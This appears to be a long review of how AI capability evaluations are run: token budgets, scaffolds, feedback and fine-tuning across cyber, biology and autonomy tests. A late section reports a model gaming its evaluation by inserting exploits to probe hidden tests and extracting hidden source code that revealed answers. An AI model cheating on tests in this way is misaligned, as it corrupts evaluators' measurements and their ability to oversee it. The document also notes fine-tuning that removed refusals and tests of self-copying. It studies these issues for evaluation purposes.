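| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HLE, it kept the models searching, and they needed about 13 answers to reach 90% of the gain. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, they needed only three. HealthBench gains a lot from extra answers but almost nothing from extra tokens because the second and third answers are short enough to fit within the usual budget.

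A curve can also be flat because attempts end early. Without feedback, 92 to 100% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, and all of them on HealthBench, ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. These attempts never used most of the 10 million tokens. The HealthBench curve therefore shows only that this scaffold could not make use of a larger budget, so a different scaffold might still benefit from one.

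All these figures count a model's best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. A user without an answer key would have to take the first or the last. When McFadyen and colleagues scored attempts made without feedback by the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They report that SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, but this can be true only of the last answer, since later answers added 12.7 points to the first-answer score.

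How much extra attempts help therefore depends on whether anyone can identify the good one. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well models arrange scattered information into a hierarchy, shows this on a smaller scale. Neither higher reasoning effort nor combining three runs by consensus or majority vote raised the mean score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but using the reference answer to choose the best of the three runs added 4.5 points.

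### One long attempt or ten short ones

Ten short attempts clearly beat one long attempt on HLE and HealthBench, though on HLE only once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On the three benchmarks with tools, splitting the budget helped only near the largest budget, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

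The 28-point gain on HealthBench is doubtful. McFadyen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38. The grader was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they are as often too high as too low, but this applies to an average, and here one success in ten is enough. A reply that deserves 0.30 would pass by luck about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such replies would pass about 99% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors cluster by question, which makes the problem smaller. The HLE gain does not have this weakness, because the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers on that benchmark.

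*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that, past a certain point in a long attempt, agents improved no faster than they would have by repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best result, and they often improved more slowly. It rated an agent's best work so far at each token budget by comparing it with work done at other budgets and by other systems. The paper attributes the slowdown largely to how agents manage their growing record of earlier work. The TerminalBench and FrontierMath curves might therefore have kept rising for longer if the agents had summarised that record better.

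### What the responsive tasks have in common

AISI's main explanation is that extra tokens help where a model can check its own work, such as by running code, and help little where feedback is weak or absent. If this is right, telling a model whether it is correct should matter most where the model can't find out for itself. The comparison between the two feedback conditions comes closest to testing this directly. On HLE, where the model has no tools, feedback added 16 points to the gain from more answers. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where it can run programs, feedback made no significant difference. HealthBench fits the explanation less well, because the models couldn't check their replies there either, yet learning their scores barely helped. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench may depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks, that the grader may not register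 further improvement, or that the scaffold did not suit the task.

Whether a task keeps a state seems to determine whether it is better to use tokens on one longer attempt or on several new ones. On a command line, a model that has installed a program or found the faulty file can build on that work, which a new attempt would have to repeat. An exam question has no such state, so a new attempt loses little and may avoid an early mistake. The gains from ten attempts divide the five benchmarks exactly this way. But the two benchmarks without a state are also the only two without tools and the only two graded by a language model, so the results can't show which of these differences is responsible.

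Longer tasks need larger token budgets because they take more steps. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a task takes a person ten times as long, it needs ten times as many tokens with an exponent of 1, and about five times as many with 0.7. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's example of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task implies a much steeper rise than these exponents allow, so those round figures are a poor basis for planning. The full analysis is still unpublished, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds outside software and cyber.

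The last possible explanation is how much room a model has to improve, since one that already solves nearly every task cannot gain much. This helps explain why newer models gained less from extra answers on HLE and TerminalBench, where they more often succeeded the first time. It does not explain the difference between the two software benchmarks. With the largest budget, the models averaged 66% on TerminalBench and 67% on SWE-Bench Pro, but only their TerminalBench scores were still rising steeply.

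### Three scaffolds on the same questions

McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget and kept the scaffold fixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied the scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from its middle level, with three attempts at each question in three scaffolds:

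- ReAct, the same kind of loop that McFadyen and colleagues used.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model takes three roles in turn. It plans, carries out the plan with tools, and judges the answer, and it goes round again if the judgement is negative.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the harder level, leaving out attempts that a technical fault at Anthropic had spoiled.

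| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

An evaluator who ran only ReAct would have placed Opus more than 20 points behind GPT-5.5, but with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, Opus leads by about 6. The choice of scaffold made little difference to GPT-5.5 at both levels, with gaps of 4 and 6 points between its highest and lowest scores. Even those gaps may be chance, since noise alone would separate the three scores, and no pair of scaffolds differed significantly for that model.

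Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held among the Claude models at the easier level, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest to strongest. At the harder level, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap of all, and Starace rejected the prediction.

There is good reason to doubt that rejection because, contrary to the original plan, ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a browser that the model operates step by step, where the others had a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the tools with that of the loop. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and at the harder level they differ by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, so the prediction holds among the Claude models. It holds less well across developers, since the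 two scaffolds differ by 11 points for Gemini, a flagship model.

The technical fault also affects the size of the largest gap. It spoiled 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Excluding those attempts gives Opus a gap of 28 points, and counting them as wrong gives 14. The fault occurred when the scaffold had dropped earlier web addresses from a long record, so it probably affected harder questions more often. If so, the planning scaffolds' true advantage is between 14 and 28 points.

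Starace originally intended to use extended reasoning but switched it off for every model to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace reasoning that the model would otherwise do unprompted, so the gaps could well be smaller with reasoning on. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment that way.

### Scaffolds for software tasks

Studies of software tasks also find large differences, though most compare results from different teams. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) collects such cases. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for software and 34% in a general one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The paper notes that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear from the data which part makes the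 difference.

More elaborate scaffolds are not reliably better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that a scaffold's effectiveness depends more on how well its interface suits the model than on how many features it has. A minimal scaffold with a few well-chosen commands performed nearly as well as full-featured ones. In one case in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cutting the tools from 15 to 2 raised the success rate from 80% to 100%.

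*Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that advanced scaffolds add most for weaker models on SWE-bench Verified and progressively less for stronger ones, though not smoothly. It suggests that models below some threshold are too weak to use a complicated scaffold, while models well above it solve most problems without one. Haiku seems to fall below this threshold on GAIA, where it did worse with the planner-then-executor scaffold than with ReAct. If this account is right, scaffolds matter most for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. That edge moves to harder tasks as models improve, so dependence on scaffolds could fall on every existing benchmark and still be large on new, harder ones.

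### Small average effects on safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that scaffolds had little effect on safety scores on average. The study scored 60,112 answers from six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Compared with asking the model directly, a ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. A third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question among several workers and combines their replies, lowered it by 7.3 points.

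The contrast with GAIA probably arises because a model can answer a question about social bias without searching the web or running a program, so a scaffold has little to add. These benchmarks also mostly measure what models tend to say, a propensity rather than a capability. The result is therefore not evidence that scaffolds are unimportant for hacking or long software projects.

Map-reduce mattered because, when it split up a multiple-choice item, it usually didn't pass the answer options to the workers, so they treated the item as an open-ended question. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats alone moves scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also need different grading methods.

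Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The 0.5% is less negligible than it sounds, because if about three quarters of all answers count as safe, one scaffold in four that lowers this share by 7.3 percentage points is enough to produce it.

The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who relied on the average would be wrong about both models, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

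## Elicitation in biology, cyber and autonomy evaluations

Developers and governments base decisions about safeguards largely on evaluations of three abilities: hacking, work with dangerous biology or chemistry, and long autonomous work. To study elicitation, researchers have mainly varied the token budget in cyber evaluations, refusals and fine-tuning in biology, and scaffolds in tests of autonomy.

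### Larger budgets in cyber evaluations

Cyber evaluations test whether a model can break into practice systems without help. AISI uses capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty, the hardest of which typically require more than ten years' experience, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model must carry out a long chain of steps. A program checks whether the model has found the flag or counts the steps it has completed.

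Until late 2025, a modest token budget did little harm to the results because many models stopped improving early. They lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failed step. In March 2026, however, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set, and gained more from the extra tokens than older models did. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner, the security company Irregular, allowed 1,000 turns. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

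Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI illustrates what this could mean for a safety decision with a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on 71 capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI has since seen higher scores with more than 100 million.

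An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, which would not deter a lone criminal. Five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost an evaluator around $3,500 per model. A large developer could easily afford that, although harder tasks and more repeats would cost more.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of three spending limits (the figures are invented). At $2 per attempt one succeeds, at $10 six succeed, and at $30 seven succeed. The cost per success is $20, then $17, then $43. A criminal looking for cheap targets might well choose the middle limit because it has the lowest cost per success. But the highest limit produces one more success, so the middle limit is the wrong choice for an evaluator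 who wants to know the most a model can do.

### Budgets, time horizons and the trend

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a task length. Evaluators record or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve relating that time to the model's success rate. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates, and the 80% horizon is the shorter of the two.

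On cyber tasks, AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the 80% horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. An evaluator using the smaller budget would have reported only about a seventh of the task length that the best models can reliably handle.

With a token budget 20 times larger, the frontier horizon became only 7 times longer. If tokens were the only limit, it should have become at least 20 times longer, because the number of tokens a task needs rises at most in proportion to the time it takes a person. Longer tasks are evidently also harder in ways that a larger budget does not fix.

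The token budget also affects the estimated speed of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had found that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. Among models released over the past year, AISI finds a trend about 60% steeper when it estimates horizons at 50 million tokens. Applied to the earlier figure, that would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months, or growth of about seventeen times a year instead of six. This conversion is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and the trend rests on a few leading models. Still, a government that planned its defences around the small-budget trend could be badly late.

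AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation limited to 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with a larger budget.

However, more tokens did not help every model on the range. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models with up to 100 million tokens each. Three were still making progress at the end, but the other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability after completing only a few steps, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of them. The curve is flat in both cases, so an evaluator also has to look at the score where it flattens.

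AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold, and it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. Neither problem casts doubt on the main result, because a score that rises with the budget shows that testing with the smaller budget missed some capability, whether the model or the scaffold made use of the extra tokens.

Developers' own reports do not always fully reflect this work. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Irregular tested the model Beam with a generous limit of 1,000 commands per exercise, but used a public scaffold that nobody had tuned for security work. The report calls Beam's hacking ability "competent but clearly bounded" and argues that success drops too sharply from medium to hard exercises for the test's limitations to change that picture. This is not a strong argument, because poor elicitation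 would also produce such a drop. Hard exercises are the ones most likely to need better tools and longer attempts. Rerunning some of them in a scaffold built for hacking would have been more convincing.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

Unlike larger budgets, further training changes a model's weights. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it also tested what an attacker could achieve by training the model further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They also trained one version for biology and one for hacking.

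The hacking version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, with a command line and a web browser. On professional-level exercises held out from training, its score rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. On the cyber ranges, every version failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and a scaffold in which the model chose the best of several possible next actions. None of the additional methods raised the score by more than four points.

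They give several reasons for the small gain. The released model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals had no effect. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for this kind of work, and a few hundred security exercises did not fix the remaining weaknesses.

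These are much the same weaknesses that kept older models from using large token budgets. The small gain from fine-tuning in August 2025 is therefore compatible with the large gains that AISI found from larger token budgets a few months later. The August result is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would help newer models, which may have different weaknesses.

Repeated attempts looked more promising than training. Wallace and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts without anyone noticing the failures, but hundreds of failed break-ins on a live network would probably attract attention.

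### Where the gains in biology came from

Biology evaluations consist mostly of questions that test whether a model knows practical details that textbooks omit, can find a mistake in a laboratory protocol, or can work out why an experiment failed. Wallace and colleagues used three tests of these kinds and a fourth of long written questions about biological threats. They trained the biology version on public and internal question sets, protocols with inserted errors, and web-browsing tasks.

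On the written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outperformed human experts, who scored about 20%. The elicitation gap was at least 20 points, and a large part of it was due to propensity, since the released model was able to answer some of the questions but refused. Anyone who treated the zero as a measure of ability would have seriously underestimated a model whose weights were about to become public.

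Results on the other tests were less striking. The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had made training data specifically for that skill. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not raise the score on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting. Most of the overall gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, the two changes that had made no difference to hacking.

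OpenAI also needed to know what the release would give attackers beyond the models they could already get. The table compares the fine-tuned version with competing models in biology.

| Rival | How fine-tuned gpt-oss compared |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (closed weights) | One point better on practical knowledge, worse on OpenAI's other tests |
| Kimi K2 (open weights) | Similar on practical knowledge |
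| DeepSeek R1 (open weights) | Slightly better at finding errors in protocols |
| Open-weight rivals on the written questions | Within noise |
| Open-weight rivals on explaining failed experiments | Significantly better |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk, and the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

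Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little, because fine-tuning them too would probably have narrowed its lead. It does not show how dangerous gpt-oss could be in absolute terms. The scores come from a serious attempt to measure that, but they are a lower bound, so "worst-case" is too strong a description. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and further pre-training might have added knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

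### Novices in a laboratory

By late 2025, models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on some of the biology questions AISI used. But when the threat is an untrained person, that person also has to elicit the model's help. A good answer to an expert's question does not show that a beginner could ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer, or do the hands-on work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training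 in using language models, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be meaningful. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

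Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the procedures. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of statistical significance. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. If it is right, a very large effect is unlikely, but only for novices with these models and this amount of training.

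Participants had trouble getting what they needed from the models. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think AI was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

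Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between these results and the benchmark scores. Benchmarks may exaggerate how useful models are to beginners, since experts write the questions, or the participants may have failed to elicit abilities the models had. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more prompting of the same kind would not have helped. That comparison is hard to interpret, though, because people who got stuck may have asked more questions.

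The trial cannot separate these explanations because it compared people with and without AI, not different ways of using it. A third group using the same models in a scaffold that experts had designed to guide beginners would have shown how much capability the participants failed to elicit. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better interfaces and more practised users could change it.

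### Autonomy and AI research

Autonomy evaluations measure how much work a model can finish without human direction. Among other skills, AISI tests those a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success on simplified versions of these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation that focuses on the danger that AI systems could make AI research more than ten times faster and the danger that they could acquire resources and keep running outside human control.

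METR measures time horizons on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, look for cheating, and check that the token budget was sufficient. This process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Choosing the scaffold on separate tasks avoids the bias of picking the best of many settings on the test itself.

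METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, shows how much effort can go into elicitation. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens for each action. The model used the extra tokens, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. A developer's product is evidently not always the best scaffold for testing its model. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with this scaffold and at less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. METR thinks Codex suits a different style of work.

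METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not verify these statements independently. An outside evaluator can hardly avoid relying on such assurances, but they cover only the methods that the developer knows about.

Performance differed little between two good general-purpose scaffolds. When METR moved its tests to AISI's software, it compared five models on the same tasks under the old and new systems (METR, 2026). The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under the old system. On an enlarged set of tasks, o3 scored almost the same under both.

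Other uncertainties are at least as large. The 95% range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and excluding seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with the enlarged set of tasks and the new software. METR (2026) describes a later correction to the statistical method that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A scaffold's effect on a model's horizon would have to be very large for a single measurement to establish it.

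Tokens beyond 5 million may have made so little difference partly because METR's tasks were too short. Only 14 of the 170 in use at the time would take a person eight hours or more, so few tasks needed a very large budget. Task length cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also failed about half of the tasks that take a person two to three hours. Newer models may gain more from extra tokens. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on MirrorCode work that would take an engineer weeks.

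### Lower bound or upper bound

A time horizon is a lower bound on what a model can do on METR's tasks, because a larger budget or, as METR accepts, a different scaffold might raise it. METR also warns that its current task set cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours. When METR enlarged the set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so it had to estimate the human time for the rest.

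For real-world work, by contrast, METR treats its results as rough upper bounds, because models have rarely done as well in practice as on its tests. The test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on other people and on knowledge nobody has written down. METR notes that models able to solve hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) adds that developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, which makes it hard to build a gradable test that does not overstate the models' ability.

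Both descriptions can be true of the same number. A model with a measured horizon of three hours might manage four-hour programming tasks in a better scaffold and still fail at an hour of ordinary office work. However, METR generalised its upper bound from past models, and the bound is most reliable for work that differs from the tests in the ways METR describes. Finding flaws in public code is much closer to a test task, because the model can work alone and check its own results. For that kind of threat, the difference between tests and real work does less to offset a score that is too low.

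Horizons measured on one kind of work also do not apply to others. METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly.

### Comparing the domains

The table sets the measured effects side by side. They come from different models and methods, so they cannot be ranked exactly.

| Domain | What changed | Effect |
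|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 to 14 hours |
| Cyber | Fine-tuning gpt-oss | No clear gain |
| Biology | Fine-tuning gpt-oss to stop refusing and to use a browser | From 0 to above the experts' 20% on one test, less on others |
| Biology | Taking the most common of several answers | No gain on one multiple-choice test |
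| Autonomy | More than 5 million tokens for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Modest gain |
| Autonomy | METR's scaffold instead of Codex | Horizon from under 1 hour to 2 hours 42 minutes |

The evidence of a large elicitation gap is clearest in cyber, where evaluators can reduce the gap with few resources. In biology, the large gap came mostly from refusals, which evaluators can remove by testing a version of the model that complies with every request. The table omits the novice trial because that trial measured how much models help people rather than an elicitation gap.

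For autonomy, the size of the gap depends heavily on the starting point. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success on a set of real programming problems by almost 40% over a minimal one, but the difference has since shown signs of shrinking. An evaluator who already uses a good scaffold may gain little from another general-purpose one. These results don't cover fine-tuning. OpenAI left self-improvement, its category for AI research, out of the worst-case study because it considered the model far from dangerous in that area and thought extra training was unlikely to help much. That expectation was reasonable in August 2025, but the study did not test it.

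There seem to be no published measurements of how using tens of millions of tokens affects performance on long biology tasks involving databases and other software. The flat curve on HealthBench's clinical questions is a poor substitute, because the models had no tools and usually stopped long before the budget ran out. There is even less evidence for chemistry. AISI tests it alongside biology, but neither the fine-tuning study nor the novice trial covered it, and results from biology may not carry over.

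## Does uneven elicitation mean that evaluations underestimate models

Because elicitation gaps differ so much between tasks, it is tempting to conclude that evaluations underestimate dangerous capabilities. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. A valid score cannot exceed the model's capability.
2. The methods that evaluators tried leave an elicitation gap on some tasks.
3. Those tasks include ones that matter for danger.
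4. The rule for turning scores into decisions does not absorb the gap.

None of these premises is about variation between tasks, and variation alone does not establish any of them.

### Variation and the size of the gap

Suppose three teams test the same model on the same three tasks. The table shows each team's elicitation gap in percentage points (the figures are invented).

| Quality of the team's elicitation | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average gap |
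|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre on every task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Excellent on two tasks, poor on one | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Poor on every task | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The first two teams underestimate the model by the same amount on average, although only one of them has an uneven gap. The team with the largest average gap has no variation across tasks.

Evaluators cannot observe the gap directly. They observe uplift, which can also vary because the model is better at some tasks than at others. Suppose a model's true capabilities on three tasks are 80%, 40% and 10%, and a plain prompt scores 40%, 40% and 10%. A scaffold then raises the first score to 80% and leaves the other two unchanged, because the model didn't need the scaffold for the second task and is bad at the third. The uplift ranges from 0 to 40 points, yet no gap remains on any task.

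Uplift shows that the weaker method's score was too low. On the first task, the plain-prompt result alone would have missed 40 points. But uplift doesn't show that the scaffold's score is also too low. *Frontier Lag* cites a METR finding that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. This shows that careless evaluations can be very inaccurate, but it doesn't establish that careful ones have been.

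An elicitation method's success on one kind of task is a common reason for confidence in it, but a weak one when success varies across tasks. A method that works on hacking exercises may not work on laboratory questions, so each kind of task needs its own check. That check could still find that the gap between measured and actual capability is small.

### Success is not proof of ability

Carro and colleagues note that failing a test does not show that a model lacks the underlying competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about failure and adds that passing a single test does not establish a competence either, although people often treat the two results differently. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording confuses her. A base model may fail the same kind of test because it cannot answer in the required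 format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show that it has the competence.

One problem is that a test can measure something other than what its label suggests. Jo and Wilson give the example of MMLU-Pro, which is meant to test general understanding and reasoning. A single question may require factual recall, language skill and several kinds of reasoning, so readers can't tell from a higher score which of these improved.

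The first premise is true by definition if capability is defined as the maximum expected score over a stated set of methods and budgets. A published score can still exceed that maximum if the model did not really do the task, if the evaluators used a method outside the set, or if the model scored well by luck.

### Cheating and leaked answers

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's score can depend on cheating, which METR (2026) defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

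METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting the attempts that used a shortcut as successes overstates the model's ability, since finding the answer to a programming task is not the same as writing the program. Counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had existed. Leaving them out removed all the data on several long tasks that strongly affect the estimate, and the range then extends to more than five years of full-time work.

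METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgment is reasonable, but evaluators most need to detect a model that departs from the trend, and they cannot use the trend to find one.

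A better remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, so that any success is genuine. Clearer instructions may help too, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Evaluators should also keep the transcripts of the cheating. Exploiting a bug in a test environment is a hacking skill, so an attempt that overstates a model's programming ability may be good evidence of a different dangerous capability.

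Leaked test questions can inflate a score without any misbehaviour by the model. Suppose a fifth of a test's questions and answers were in the training data. If the model gets all of those right and 40% of the others, it scores 52%, which is 12 points too high. Evaluators can detect this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and keeping them private. If the model scores 52% on the old questions and 40% on the new ones, the 40% is the better measure.

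### Help and training that a misuser would not have

A score can also be too high because the evaluators gave the model help that someone misusing it could not give. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget on Humanity's Last Exam from the usual level to the maximum. The score rose by 15.5 points when they told the model whether its answers were correct, and by 8.3 points when they did not. A person who doesn't know the answers could not give the model that feedback.

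Whether this makes a score misleading depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic when something outside the model can check the answer, for example by running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. An intruder knows when a break-in has worked, so feedback seems fair in a cyber evaluation. But someone asking how to fix a failed experiment may need a week in the laboratory to find out whether the advice was right.

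Evaluators can deal with this by testing under both conditions and using the result that fits the threat. But the difference between the two may shrink, because a misuser could ask a language model to choose among the answers a model has submitted without feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues tried this in a small pilot, it seemed to recover much of what was lost on some benchmarks by scoring only the first or last answer.

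Fine-tuning raises a similar problem when it teaches the evaluated skill, because the higher score may hold only for the types of exercise used in training. To detect this, evaluators need to hold out whole types of exercise, since a model would score just as high on individual exercises held out from the types it trained on.

Even a score that holds up on new types of exercise overstates what customers can do if the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let them fine-tune the model.

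### The best of many noisy results

Elicitation means trying many methods and reporting the best result. If the scores are noisy, part of the best method's lead will often be due to luck.

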